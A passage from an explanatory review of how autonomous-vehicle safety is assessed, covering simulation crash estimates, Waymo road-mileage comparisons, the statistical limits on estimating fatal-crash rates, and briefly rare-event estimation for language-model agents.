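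The proposed assessment also includes a fixed set of driving tasks, similar to a driving test. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test of only unusual situations would miss many failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) covers 14 driving skills and runs each test case three times. Three runs can reveal frequent failures but will usually miss rare ones, since a car that fails a case 10% of the time still passes all three runs 73% of the time.

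*TeraSim* (2025) used around 6,000 simulated episodes to estimate that Autoware's planning software crashes 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or about once every 240 miles. This is too often to be called rare, and about 2,000 times its estimate for human drivers. The simulator gave the software perfect information about surrounding objects, so perception errors cannot explain the result. Either the software is far from ready for such traffic or the simulated traffic is harsher than real traffic, and the simulation alone can't show which. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing simulators represent driver behaviour, vehicle motion and the mix of dangerous scenes. It uses records of real crashes to guide its own simulated traffic.

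Researchers have also applied rare-event estimation to language-model agents. Yang and colleagues slightly change the model's weights to make a rare behaviour more common, then sample from the changed model. They tested this method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities. Comparison with these independent estimates can show that the method's own estimates are consistently too low, which repeating the method would not reveal.

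### What road mileage can establish

Driverless fleets now provide evidence that doesn't depend on a simulator. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 420 crashes over that distance. Chance would typically change that count by only about 5%, so the mileage is enough to compare overall crash rates.

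The comparisons so far favour the driverless fleet. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, as reported in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). An earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the main uncertainty is whether the two groups are comparable.

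Fatal crashes, however, are too rare for 200 million miles to show reliably whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the human fatal crash rate in 2022 at about 1.34 per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal crashes on average over that distance. It would have at most one about 25% of the time, compared with about 61% for a fleet half as dangerous. Even no fatal crashes in 200 million miles would not quite be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is safer than average, because that takes about 224 million miles without one. Estimating a fatal crash rate this low to within 30%, the precision that Feng and colleagues used, would take about 2.2 billion miles.

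These calculations assume that the risk per mile stays constant, but it can change when developers update the software or operators expand to new roads and weather. Earlier miles are then weaker evidence about the current system, and a serious fault that appears only in snow may never show up in Phoenix, however many miles the cars drive there.

Only a few operators publish their mileage, but crash reports can provide some information without it. Jang compared the types of crash in 828 federal incident reports from 2021 to 2024 with those in a national sample of human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). Without mileage, the comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. It also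 depends heavily on one company, since 455 of the 456 vehicles that met the strictest definition of driverless operation belonged to Waymo.

The risk of death can be estimated from the more frequent minor crashes by assuming that crashes are as likely to be fatal as they are with human drivers, but Jang's data give a reason for caution. Injuries occurred in 28% of the driverless crashes compared and 66% of the human ones, but about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference.
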